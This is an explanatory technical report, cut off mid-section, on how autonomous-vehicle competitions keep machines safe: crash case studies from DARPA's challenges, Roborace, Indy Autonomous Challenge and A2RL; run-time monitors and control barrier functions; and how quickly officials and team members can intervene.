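DARPA defined the desert route as a list of GPS points with a permitted width on either side. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered a converted Ford van called Alice, which had to stay in this corridor. Cremean (2006), a member of the team, gives a timeline in *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation*.

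Two of Alice's medium-range lidars failed about four minutes after the start, and the van carried on without them. After half an hour it passed under high-voltage power lines, which interfered with GPS reception. The position estimate then relied heavily on the inertial measurement unit, whose errors accumulate. When new GPS readings differed from the estimate, the software stopped the van to correct a drift of about 4 metres.

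Stopping was sensible, but the GPS signal was still poor, so the estimate changed only slowly. The software treated the slow change as a sign that the estimate had settled, and the van set off again.

Alice, the van, was now travelling about 8 degrees away from its estimated direction, enough to drift 4 metres sideways for every 30 metres it covered. Its software estimated that it was driving straight down the corridor, but it was heading for a row of concrete barriers. The long-range lidar detected the barriers, but the software put them in the wrong place on its map. The short-range lidar also detected them, but *Case Study* (Murray, 2006) gives its range as only 3 metres. Alice hit a barrier at 6.3 m/s. At that speed, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 6.5 metres to stop.

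DARPA sent a pause command at almost the same moment. The van knocked over the barrier, drove over it and stopped. Its software then corrected its position estimate by about 9.5 metres, which put the van outside the corridor, and DARPA disabled it.

Alice had a check for leaving the corridor, but it used the same position estimate as the steering. At the qualifying event, the estimate drifted outside the corridor while the van was in a tunnel. This triggered the check, and the software reversed the van several times, which took it out of the real corridor and led DARPA to end the run.

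A system can widen its margin or stop when its position becomes uncertain, but only if it measures that uncertainty realistically. Alice's position estimate was wrong but was assigned high confidence. Safeguard compares two GPS sources, which can reveal a fault in one of them, but interference such as that from the power lines could affect both at once. Cremean adds that the team had no system-level response to the failed lidars and that the software allowed high speeds based on long-range data. At a lower speed, the short-range lidar would have had a better chance of detecting obstacles in time.

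### Concrete barriers

A concrete barrier works without software, electricity or a position estimate. The wall at Thruxton stopped the DevBot after its steering received a meaningless number. A geofence could have triggered the brakes, but the car had just left the grid and the wall was close.

Alice's crash also shows that a barrier has to suit the machine. The van knocked one over at only 6.3 m/s. At 61 m/s, the top speed that Herrmann and colleagues calculated for the DevBot 2.0, a car has about 94 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. A light fence may do very little to stop a vehicle. In the 2004 race, Caltech's earlier vehicle left the road and went through a fence, according to DARPA's notes, which Overbot reproduces. DARPA disabled the vehicle after it tried to return to the road and could not get back through the fence.

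A barrier also turns an escape into a crash, which matters if there is a person in the car. It is difficult to move, and unlike a geofence, it cannot slow a machine down before it reaches the boundary. Organisers can also redraw a geofence between runs. The two complement each other because the geofence can stop a machine gently while the position estimate is good, and the barrier still works when the estimate is wrong.

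### A boundary set by a regulator

Public authorities can also decide where autonomous machines may go. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers driverless testing as well as the passenger service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

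Keeping cars off freeways should be simple for Waymo, because freeways appear on maps and a route planner can leave them out. Construction zones are harder because road crews set them up and move them, so a map may be out of date and the car has to recognise the cones and signs itself.

Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in every city that had them, including those outside California. As of 18 November, the suspension was still in force. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

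## How can a command be checked before it moves the machine?

A run-time monitor is software or hardware that checks the controller while the machine runs and can block or replace a command before it reaches the motors, brakes or steering. It can act earlier than an emergency stop, which usually depends on someone noticing a problem, or a barrier, which works only once a machine has left its course.

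A monitor can supervise a person as well as a program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. It dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

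### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers often build such monitors on a design called the Simplex architecture, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has shown that this controller is safe. A much simpler controller, which may do little more than stop the machine, serves as a backup. The monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup when the situation becomes dangerous.

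With this design, engineers have to prove that only the monitor and the backup are safe, and these are usually much simpler than the main controller. A racing team can also change its main software without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller itself.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but to stop in time it would have to brake at about 170 times the acceleration of gravity. A monitor that checked only for contact would act too late, so it has to check whether the car can still stop.

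Suppose a car drives towards a wall at a steady 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Braking takes 33.3 metres. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car travels another 10 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks. So the monitor must hand over no later than about 45 metres from the wall.

For most machines the limit is harder to calculate, because it depends on steering, balance and other moving objects as well as speed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the available methods into formulas prepared in advance, proofs computed while the machine runs, and fixed approximations of the safe region. Designers have to balance computing time against caution, because a machine that relies on an approximation that is quick to compute may switch to the backup long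 before it needs to.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it used the same threshold in both directions, a car near the limit could switch rapidly between the two controllers, which might make the car unstable. One remedy is to return control only after the car is back within the threshold by some margin.

### Limiting a command instead of replacing the controller

A monitor can also correct the main controller's command and leave that controller in charge. A common way to do this uses a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose the function so that h(x) is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. In its simplest form, the condition for a safe command is:

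dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. When the machine is far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Control Barrier Functions* that, under certain mathematical assumptions, a machine that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition will stay there.

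For the car approaching the wall, a suitable h is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The distance to the wall is d, the speed is v and the strongest possible braking is a. The distance shrinks at rate v. If the controller requests an acceleration u (negative for braking), the braking distance v²/(2a) changes at rate vu/a. The condition therefore becomes:

−v − vu/a ≥ −αh

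Rearranging gives the highest acceleration the monitor can allow:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with a = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | Distance left after full braking (h) | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | +4 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | −2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −5 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s² at 60 metres, the monitor changes it to braking at 2 m/s². If the controller is already braking at 4 m/s², the monitor leaves the command unchanged. For a machine with several actuators, the monitor solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one requested.

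A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 1, the car could still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² 60 metres from the wall. It would then have to brake later and harder, leaving less margin if the brakes respond late. A team that wants a faster lap has a reason to choose a large α.

The proof also depends on the figures in the model. Suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², but the monitor still uses 6. A car that starts full braking 33.3 metres from the wall will hit it at 10 m/s. Ames and colleagues point out that when noise or a modelling error pushes a machine out of the safe region, the same condition drives it back, because it then requires h to rise. But this car would have to brake harder than 6 m/s² to meet that condition, which it cannot do.

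### HALO: monitors for a 150 mph race car

The University of Virginia's car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge has a group of monitors that check for particular faults in its software and data. *HALO*, which describes the system, sorts the faults into three classes:

| Fault class | What goes wrong | Expected frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node health | A program crashes or freezes | No more than about once a season | Critical |
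| Data health | A reading is inaccurate, late or missing | At least once a week | Marginal |
| Behavioural safety | The data are good, but the software makes an unsafe choice | Every time the car is on track | Critical |

"Critical" means that a crash is likely unless something intervenes at once.

**Node health.** A node is one of the programs that make up the car's software. The important nodes send heartbeat signals to a monitor. If one fails, the monitor normally has another node bring the car to a gradual stop. If that node has failed, the monitor sets the target speed to zero itself. If the speed controller has failed too, the monitor sends a moderate braking command directly. If the link to the actuators has also failed, the software cannot stop the car, and people must shut off the engine by radio.

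If lidar data stop arriving, the monitor alerts the operator instead of stopping the car. The operator may let the car continue if it is alone on the track.

**Data health.** One monitor selects the car's source of position data. It normally uses an estimate that combines satellite navigation with motion sensors and arrives 100 times a second. If the uncertainty of that estimate exceeds 35 centimetres, the monitor switches to satellite positions alone, which arrive 20 times a second, and the car slows down.

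Another monitor orders a gradual stop if important data no longer arrive. It waits half a second for satellite positions, 10 seconds for the team's base station and 25 seconds for race control, the officials who signal to the cars. The team chose half a second because a car at 40 m/s travels 20 metres in that time. At 150 mph, it would travel 34 metres.

The longer limits prevent false stops where radio reception is poor. But a car travelling at 40 m/s covers a kilometre in 25 seconds, and it might not receive a red flag during that time. The team accepted this risk partly because the base station could still stop the car.

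**Behavioural safety.** The last monitor sets the car's speed according to race control's flags. After the car overtakes a rival, the monitor also stops it from returning to the inside line until a set number of the most recent distance readings all show it at least 30 metres ahead.

Suppose one reading in ten is wrong and the errors are independent. If the monitor required four of the last five readings to agree, false readings would meet this requirement about once in 2,200 cases. But errors often occur together, for example when the same reflection confuses several lidar scans, so the real improvement would be smaller.

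The team illustrated each class with data recorded at the Indianapolis and Las Vegas speedways. In one case, the uncertainty of the combined position estimate rose just above the limit while the satellite position stayed accurate to about a centimetre. The monitor switched to the satellite data and the car continued.

In another, the program that chooses the position source crashed. After half a second without a heartbeat, the node monitor took over choosing the source. When the program that supplied the positions also crashed, the monitor ordered a gradual stop.

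In the third case, an overtake, the perception software stopped detecting the rival several times and sometimes wrongly placed it a safe distance behind. The monitor kept the car on the outside line until the readings settled at about 53 metres.

The team had too little track time for systematic tests, so these examples don't show how often the monitors miss a fault or stop the car unnecessarily. The system also relies on its monitors working, although the node monitor and the gradual-stop node check each other's heartbeats. No monitor checks the wheel-speed readings, which the speed controller uses all the time.

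### The steering command that was not a number

A check can miss a fault because of how a programmer wrote the check. The DevBot that hit the wall at Thruxton in October 2020 had safety checks that were supposed to trigger emergency braking if part of the system failed. One of the team's four engineers explained what went wrong in a statement that a forum user copied into *RoboRace*, a thread started by AudiMan2011.

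A brief spike in the controller's inputs during the initialisation lap probably produced the "not a number" steering value, and the team had written its checks only for numbers. A typical check rejects a steering angle above the maximum or below the minimum. In software, any such comparison with "not a number" is false, so neither test rejects the value. The car's internal data network had no code for "not a number", so the steering received a very large number instead.

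Accepting a value only if it lies between the minimum and maximum would avoid this, because that comparison is also false. The published outline of HALO's data check uses the weaker form, so a team that copied it exactly would need another test.

A second check close to the steering could have prevented the hard right turn, but only if it rejected the command containing the very large number. Many controllers instead reduce an excessive value to the maximum allowed, which in this case would still have caused the turn.

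*Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) reports that the invalid value was on the team's screens before the start, but it was among about 1,500 others and every warning indicator was green. The team corrected its software and came second the next day in a replacement car.

### How the Munich car crashed at Modena

In May 2019, a DevBot 2.0 race car crashed during qualifying at Modena in Italy, even though every program was running and every value was a valid number. The Technical University of Munich team had tested its software in the real car for about 20 days. *Autonomous Driving* (Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

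The software planned each lap within a limit on tyre grip. Tyres share their grip between braking and cornering, so a car that is cornering hard has less left for braking. The team described this with the formula:

(|aₓ|/aₓ,max)ᵇ + (|aᵧ|/aᵧ,max)ᵇ ≤ 1

Here aₓ is the car's sideways acceleration in a corner, aᵧ is its acceleration or braking along the direction of travel, and each has its own maximum. The exponent b, between 1 and 2, sets how much grip the tyres have left for braking or accelerating while the car corners. With b = 2, a car using 80% of its cornering limit can use up to 60% of its braking limit.

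At Modena, the team set both maxima at 13.5 m/s² and multiplied them by a scale factor for each lap. The factor was 0.8 while the tyres warmed up, then 0.9, then 0.925 for the timed lap. For the last lap it returned to 0.8 to cool the tyres and brakes and keep them in good condition for the race.

The software was supposed to change the factor at the start line, but it used the end of its map as the start line. At Modena, the map ended at the pit lane exit, about 170 metres past the start line and close to the first corner. The team had not noticed because the car had always stopped before that point in earlier runs.

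The crash then unfolded as follows:

1. The car completed its timed lap and crossed the start line with the higher factor still in force. A lap earlier, it had reached 198 km/h on the same straight.
2. The factor dropped to 0.8 just before the first corner. The planner could now request less braking, but the car was still travelling at the speed that the higher factor had allowed.
3. As the car turned in, cornering took up more of the permitted grip, so the planner requested less braking. At about 100 km/h, it requested none. On the previous lap, the car had slowed to 65 km/h.
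4. The car could not turn tightly enough. It ran wide into the gravel and hit the tyre barriers at about 60 km/h.

The crash destroyed nearly the whole left side of the car. Nobody was on board and nobody was hurt.

Lowering the limit was meant to make the last lap gentler, but it lengthened the braking distance. By a rough calculation, slowing from 198 to 65 km/h takes 108 metres at 0.925 of the maximum and 125 metres at 0.8. The team found that the switch came only a few metres too late for the car to slow enough. Taking the same curve at 100 km/h instead of 65 takes about 2.4 times as much sideways grip.

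The paper's summary attributes the crash to "a minor change in environmental influences", but its detailed analysis points to the track layout rather than the weather or the surface. The track was dry and the tyres were in good condition. The team had lowered the factor in the same way at other tracks, where the switch did not come so close to a corner.

### Why the car's safety functions did not help

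The planner also sent the controller an emergency plan, which followed the same path but braked to a stop as fast as possible. This plan failed for two reasons.

The emergency plan used the same reduced grip limit as the normal plan. It had originally used the full limit, but this caused a problem at Monteblanco when the car followed another closely. The team reduced the emergency limit as a quick fix and did not investigate further. As a result, the emergency plan requested no more braking than the normal plan in the corner at Modena.

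The controller also switched to the emergency plan too late. It was set to switch if the planner stopped sending messages for 300 milliseconds, if the position sensors developed certain faults, if the car slid too far sideways, or if the car was 3 metres off its path for more than 300 milliseconds. None of these checks tested whether the car could physically follow the plan. The car reached the 3-metre limit just before the middle of the corner, when even using the full grip limit could not have stopped it in time.

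In Simplex terms, the car had a backup, but it depended on the same calculation as the main planner, and the switch did not activate it until recovery was impossible.

The team proposed several fixes:

- The software should not lower the grip limit if this makes the plan impossible.
- The emergency plan should use the full limit, and the controller should switch to it when the car is 1.5 metres off its path instead of 3.
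- The scale factor should change at the real start line.
- The controller should check that the car can follow each plan and that the emergency plan ends at a standstill. If either check fails, it should use the last valid emergency plan.

The feasibility check would have had the best chance of preventing the crash, because it could have rejected the plan before the car left its path. Checking a plan is also easier than producing a correct one. However, the team had tuned the full limit for warm tyres, so an emergency plan that uses it on a first lap could require more grip than the tyres have.

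For the longer term, the team proposed a second planner, developed independently and perhaps running on separate hardware, and a monitor called the Supervisor to judge whether each plan is safe. The team also began setting up automatic nightly tests of all the software.

### Six steps for reporting a crash

The Munich team found few detailed public explanations of crashes by autonomous vehicles. Companies had filed 186 collision reports in California, on three-page forms that covered matters such as weather and road surface but did not explain which part of the software had failed. The team proposed that every report on a crash, or on a case where the autonomous system had to give up control, should follow six steps:

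1. Describe the vehicle, including its purpose, mass, sensors and computers.
2. Explain the parts of the software and how they communicate.
3. Give the setting and a step-by-step account of what the vehicle did.
4. Explain in detail which software failed and why the safety systems did not prevent the crash, using measured data.
5. Discuss how to prevent the failure, detect such errors and find them earlier in tests.
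6. Set out what will change in future versions of the software.

The method was useful at Modena. The team writes that if it had not described the track first, it would have concentrated on the software and missed how the software and the track interacted. The fourth step matters most for other teams because it covers the safeguards as well as the original fault.

Betz and colleagues compare their aim with that of air accident investigators, who try to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. But those investigators are independent, and none of the six steps calls for an outside investigator or for publishing the raw logs. A team protecting its reputation or its racing secrets could follow the format and still leave out something important.

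### When stopping causes the crash

A monitor can also cause an accident by stopping a machine at the wrong moment. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (Ali, Jardali and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash of Indiana University's car at the Indianapolis speedway. The software that carries messages between the car's programs froze intermittently, which delayed the heartbeat signal to the low-level controller. The controller went into emergency mode, applied the brakes and held the steering at its last position. The car was coming out of a turn, where it needed to straighten its wheels, and it crashed.

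A real fault, the frozen software, triggered the stop, but the response assumed that braking with fixed steering was safe, which is more reasonable on a straight than in a turn. HALO's gradual stop and Formula Student's emergency brake both allow the car to keep steering. A car that has lost its main computer can keep steering only if another computer has a recent path to follow.

Even a reliable monitor can produce false stops, because it makes so many checks. If it runs 100 times a second and wrongly orders a stop once in a million checks, the chance of at least one false stop in an hour is about 30%. Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces this risk but delays the response to a real fault. Teams that fear losing a run to a false stop have a reason to loosen the monitor or switch it off.

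### Monitors for learned controllers

A monitor that checks only a controller's commands needs no information about how the controller produced them, so it can supervise a neural network as easily as a hand-written planner. Recent work has focused on keeping such monitors independent and fast.

Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network and its monitor on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts. The monitor's part also contains the backup controller and the links to the sensors and motors, so the neural network cannot send commands directly to the motors. In tests with a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover, the backup controller prevented failures caused by the neural network. A fault in the chip could still disable both parts.

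Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, run their Supervisor on separate hardware. They added checks on acceleration, steering and whether plans arrive on time. In a test with 800 recorded plans, the small dedicated processor averaged 1.1 milliseconds and never took more than 1.2. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.5. The slower processor is the better choice for a monitor because engineers can rely on its worst case.

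The prototype does not yet check plans for collisions, so a plan to drive into a parked car could pass. When the team adds collision checks, the Supervisor will get the positions of other vehicles from the main software. If that software fails to detect a car, the Supervisor's checks will not account for it either. The prototype's fallback is also unfinished.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this weakness by applying the Simplex idea to perception. It pairs learned perception software with a simpler safety system and lets the two exchange information. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, let the safe controller send limited information to the complex one, to reduce unnecessary switches to the backup. Such exchanges can make a monitor less disruptive, but engineers must keep errors in the learned software from spreading to the safety system.

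*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda for controllers that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. It proposes the same division of authority, in which the learned controller suggests an action and the monitor determines whether it reaches the machine. If a language model outputs a command for a drone to fly forward two metres, the monitor can check the resulting movement without interpreting the text.

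The monitor can enforce only limits that engineers have written in a form it can compute. Engineers can easily write an h(x) for the distance to a wall, but they would find it much harder to write one that distinguishes firm but fair overtaking from forcing a rival off the track.

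## Who can intervene, and can they act in time?

Monitors cannot assess every situation, so contests also let people slow or stop a machine. These people may work for the organisers or for the team that entered the machine, which affects what they can see, how fast they can act and what they lose by acting.

### An official behind every robot

For the 2007 Urban Challenge final, DARPA assigned a chase vehicle to each of the 11 robots. Fletcher and colleagues explain that the chase driver supervised the robot and could pause it by radio or, in extreme cases, disable it.

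The chase drivers worked for DARPA, so they had no competitive reason to avoid pausing a robot. They shared the road with the robots, so their own safety gave them a reason to stop one early. Each driver also had only one robot to watch.

A person following a robot can see where it is, but not what its software plans to do next. Ben, the Ben Franklin Racing Team's car, got through one junction without mounting the curb. The driver following it then came upon Cornell's robot Skynet in the wrong lane and drove onto the curb to get past.

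The chase vehicles also took up road space. Skynet was in the wrong lane because it had started to overtake a queue. The rules banned overtaking close to a junction, but the three cars ahead of Skynet, one of them a chase vehicle, put it just far enough back for the ban not to apply.

### A pause that nearly caused a collision

About an hour and a half into the final, Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's robot, merged in front of Ben. Its chase vehicle had no room to follow and ended up behind Ben. The cars continued onto George Boulevard in the left lane and had to move to the right lane before turning at the end.

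1. DARPA decided to pause Knight Rider as soon as it reached the right lane. It expected Ben to drive past on the left, which would let the chase vehicle catch up.
2. Ben checked that it had enough space and began to move right as well.
3. The pause stopped Knight Rider in the lane that Ben was entering.
4. DARPA paused Ben in time to prevent a collision.

DARPA had a good reason to reunite the robot with its supervisor, and on an empty road the pause would have been harmless. But Ben also had to move to the right before the road ended, so its lane change was predictable. If DARPA had paused both robots, it would not have had to guess what Ben would do. It did pause both robots in at least three other encounters that day.

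Race cars leave much less room for this kind of mistake. Suppose one car is 30 metres directly behind another, both travelling at 170 mph (76 m/s), and an official stops only the leader. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 76 metres for every second that the follower reacts late, so a delay of 0.4 seconds is enough to cause a collision. Sending the stop signal to both cars at once is therefore safer.

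### Flags and a kill switch at Indianapolis

The Indy Autonomous Challenge divided the power to intervene between race control and the team. Under its rules for the 2021 event at Indianapolis, a semi-final run counted as clean only if the car drove without a chase car and obeyed every command from race control. The commands were electronic flags:

| Flag | What the car had to do |
|---|---|
| Orange | Start the engine |
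| Yellow | Leave the pit box at the start of the run; on the track, stay within 75 mph |
| Green | Drive at racing speed |
| Red | Stop on the track |
| Black | Return to the pits, with no speed limit before the pit lane |
| "Meatball" | Cut top speed by at least 15% for the rest of the run |
| Purple | Shut off the engine |

*HALO* defines the purple flag and gives the yellow-flag limit as 65 mph instead of 75. At Las Vegas, the limit was 80. A car with the wrong event's settings could therefore follow its programmed yellow-flag limit and still drive too fast.

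The flags also protected people on the track. In the semi-final, the organisers moved pylons onto the front straight while the car was still on its cool-down lap. Race control then stopped the car with a red flag and sent a green flag only after checking that the track was safe.

A flag reaches the car by radio and works only if the team's own software reads it and acts on it. The pause command that the XAV-250 truck did not respond to had the same weakness, so the car still needs a separate way to shut off the engine.

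After the yellow flag sent the car out of its pit box, the team could watch its data but could not control it with the keyboard or joystick. If something looked wrong, the team had two main options.

The kill switch was for problems that could not wait for race control. A team member could use it to stop the car from the pits, but this ended the run. Handling the keyboard or joystick also ended the run.

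**The meatball flag** was for a car that behaved badly at high speed. When the team asked, race control sent the flag, which cut the car's speed by 15%. Nobody could reverse the cut during that run, so a team could not use the flag to slow the car and then speed it up again. A 15% cut in speed reduces both kinetic energy and braking distance by about 28%. It ruins a fast lap, but the car can finish.

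A team could lose a run unnecessarily by using the kill switch too early, or lose the car by waiting too long. Losing a run mattered less in the final, because a team's best speed from the semi-final still counted.

### When a stopped car got another try

The 2021 rules also reduced the cost of some stops. A team automatically got another attempt if one of these problems interrupted its run:

- The engine did not start on the orange flag.
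- The car could not shift out of first gear.
- The car stopped itself after losing contact with the flag system for more than 10 seconds.
- Race control sent the wrong flags.
- The car stopped in "System State 16", one of its internal status codes.
- The car stopped because the network that carried its data to the pits had timed out for 30 seconds or more.

The race director could grant further attempts for other hardware problems, and teams had to be ready to explain what had gone wrong. If a car stopped itself on the track, its team could also ask race control to restart it with a red flag and then a green one.

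These rules gave teams less reason to remove a useful safety check, but the time limits mattered. *HALO* stops the car after 10 seconds without contact with the team's base station. Under the 2021 rules, that stop would not have earned an automatic repeat, because the network timeout had to be at least 30 seconds. A team that wanted a guaranteed repeat therefore had a reason to let its car drive unsupervised for another 20 seconds.

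### A trained team member in Formula Student

Formula Student relies partly on a person called the Autonomous System Responsible. Formula Student Germany required driverless teams to submit this person's qualification by 19 June 2026, more than seven weeks before the event.

A team member who knows the car can recognise odd behaviour sooner than an official who has never seen it drive. But if that team member holds the stop button, pressing it ends their own team's run, so the rules give them an incentive to delay. A DARPA chase driver had no such incentive. The rules do not show how often team members have delayed a stop for this reason.

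Officials keep some control through the electronic radio keys they can issue for each run. The team must set a switch on the car to match the key, then return the key immediately after the run. If someone sets the switch wrongly, the receiver should pick up no signal and keep the car shut down.

The car's emergency receiver reports its status every 30 milliseconds, including whether someone has pressed stop. Formula Student requires these messages to be traceable in the car's data log. Officials can compare the time of the stop with the car's speed and steering to see whether the person hesitated.

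### How Indy's rules changed

According to *er.autopilot 1.0*, the organisers changed the rules for the overtaking matches at Las Vegas in January 2022 so that most teams could take part at their current level of readiness.

One rule change at the Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES* let teams adjust their car's target speed from the pits during a run. A worried team could now slow its car without ending the run, but teams could also speed up their cars to complete a pass. A team could send no other commands while its car was overtaking.

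Race control assigned one car to defend and the other to attack, and a waving green flag allowed the attacker to pass. The attacker had to stay at least 2 metres to the side of the defender, or 30 metres behind if their paths crossed. The race director could end the match and disqualify a car for breaking this rule. Disqualification may discourage a dangerous move, but it comes too late to prevent a collision.

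Saba, Adetunji and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* that defenders had more freedom to choose their line in the 2022–23 season. This made overtaking harder and gave officials less certainty about where the cars would go.

In the 2024 time trial at Indianapolis, teams could raise the car's maximum speed in steps, but only before it reached the start-finish line. Ali and colleagues could also take over with a joystick in an emergency, or order a stop if any reading on their screens looked wrong.

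In January 2025, four cars raced together for 20 laps, according to the Indy Autonomous Challenge (2025). Officials have much more to watch as the field grows, because two cars form one pair that could collide, while four form six pairs and six form fifteen.

### Race control in Abu Dhabi

At the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League event, in April 2024, teams could not interact with their cars during official sessions. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning car, from the Technical University of Munich. The car always had to obey race control, and its team could intervene only in testing.

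Kanal reports in *Everything we learned from the inaugural A2RL autonomous race* that each car also had a remote "red button" that shut it off. During the final, the leading car spun and was stranded on the track. Yellow flags limited the other cars to 40 km/h, and they returned to the pits. Racing resumed after the stranded car restarted.

*Mission Performance* (Lambertini, Pini et al., 2026) describes the flags used in the second season, when up to six cars raced together. The first flag sends the cars out for slow laps, with the leader limited to 100 km/h. The green flag removes that limit and allows overtaking. After an incident, the yellow flag limits every car to 80 km/h. Teams cannot send commands to their car from the time it leaves the pit lane until it returns.

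Because the team cannot ask for a lower speed, the software must decide when to slow down. Lambertini and colleagues' system divides the track into sectors and checks how well the car is holding the road 20 times a second. If the car slides too much in a sector, or strays more than a metre from its path, the system lowers the speed there on the next lap. Unlike Indy's meatball flag, this change is reversible and affects only one sector. Because it takes effect a lap later, other systems, such as anti-lock brakes, have to correct a slide as it happens.

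Tyres cool and lose grip during slow laps under a yellow flag, so a car that went straight back to its earlier pace could slide off the track. The software therefore limits the car's pace according to tyre temperature.

The Munich car had three automatic responses to faults. It could slow to a stop while still planning its path, or brake as hard as possible along its last safe emergency path. If it could no longer drive safely, it applied all its brakes and straightened the steering. Straight wheels leave more grip for braking, but in a corner they may take the car off the track.

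### How far a car travels before it brakes

At 76 m/s, a car covers 114 metres in 1.5 seconds, a plausible delay for a person in the pits to react and for the radio to deliver the command. With braking at 15 m/s², it needs about another 193 metres to stop:

d = 76 × 1.5 + 76²/(2 × 15) ≈ 307 metres

The person may also be looking at old data. The HALO car sends data to the pits five times a second, so it can travel 15 metres between updates.

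Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, measured a delay of 277 milliseconds through the whole software chain of Oxford Brookes University's 2025 student car. They compare it with published reaction times for people. The table applies these delays to a car at 76 m/s:

| Who or what reacts | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
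| Oxford Brookes software | 0.277 s | 21 m | 214 m |
| Typical driver | 0.6–0.7 s | 46–53 m | 238–246 m |
| Person in the pits (assumed) | 1.5 s | 114 m | 307 m |
| Person taking over a vehicle with no prior information | 6–8 s | 456–608 m | 649–801 m |

With a 277-millisecond delay, the car barely stops in time for an obstacle 214 metres away. With a 1.5-second delay, it hits the obstacle at about 53 m/s (118 mph). If asking race control for a flag takes the team five seconds, the car travels 380 metres before braking. This is why the 2021 rules included a kill switch.

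Amaritei and colleagues conclude that their software reacts faster than racing drivers, who took about 330 milliseconds in a simple button test. The margin is small, and they acknowledge that the comparison is difficult. A driver who expects a hazard may react sooner, but a button test does not involve deciding what to do.

Published software timings also need careful interpretation. *The Autonomous Racing Software Stack of the KIT19d* (2020) gives cycle times below 50 milliseconds for all of a Formula Student car's systems, but data pass through several programs in turn, so the total delay can be longer than any one cycle. In *An Analysis of Software Latency for a High-Speed Autonomous Race Car* (2023), Betz, Karle and colleagues measured the full path on an Indy car, from detecting an obstacle to the vehicle's response.

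In this example, a faster reaction shortens the stopping distance more than better brakes do. Raising the deceleration from 15 to 20 m/s², about the highest the Munich car reached, shortens it by 48 metres, while cutting the delay from 1.5 to 0.277 seconds shortens it by 93 metres. *A2RL autonomous racecars take to the track in Abu Dhabi* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the Abu Dhabi cars received stronger emergency braking for the second season, which adjusts to the car's speed.

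### What people can handle

Race officials can be useful even though they react slowly, because they may know about a hazard that the car cannot yet detect. The Munich car could track other cars up to 200 metres away. Braking at 15 m/s², it needs 193 metres to stop from 76 m/s, which leaves less than a tenth of a second to react to a stationary car. It might steer around the obstacle, but it could not rely on stopping. An official who knows about a stranded car can slow the whole field well before it arrives. At 80 km/h, a car with a 277-millisecond delay before braking stops in about 23 metres.

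People are therefore well placed to handle a blocked track, someone near the course or a car that becomes less stable from lap to lap. The car itself must respond to a failed sensor, a lost steering command, a sudden slide or a rival that brakes just ahead. A person is also a much better backup at low speed. A Formula Student car travelling at 40 km/h stops in 23 metres, assuming a 1.5-second delay before it brakes at 10 m/s².

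Some hazards are difficult for both. A person may see that the software has misjudged a rival's movement, but too late to prevent a crash. In 2007, DARPA paused Talos and another robot, Caroline, only after they had touched, although both were moving slowly. If organisers cannot trust the software to judge such situations at racing speed, they need to keep cars further apart or limit how fast they go.

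A person is well suited to deciding when a car should restart, because a car stopped in a safe place can wait. Caltech's van Alice crashed in 2005 after restarting by itself while its position estimate was still wrong. Under Indy's 2021 rules, a car that had stopped itself on the track needed a request from its team and new flags from race control before it could continue.

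## Why have autonomous vehicles hit each other?

Explaining a collision between two autonomous vehicles requires both teams' logs, because each car was reacting to the other. The best-documented case is the collision between MIT's and Cornell's cars at DARPA's Urban Challenge in November 2007. The two teams compared their logs afterwards and published a joint study.

### Seven encounters in six hours

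Fletcher and colleagues list these collisions and near misses between robots in the final:
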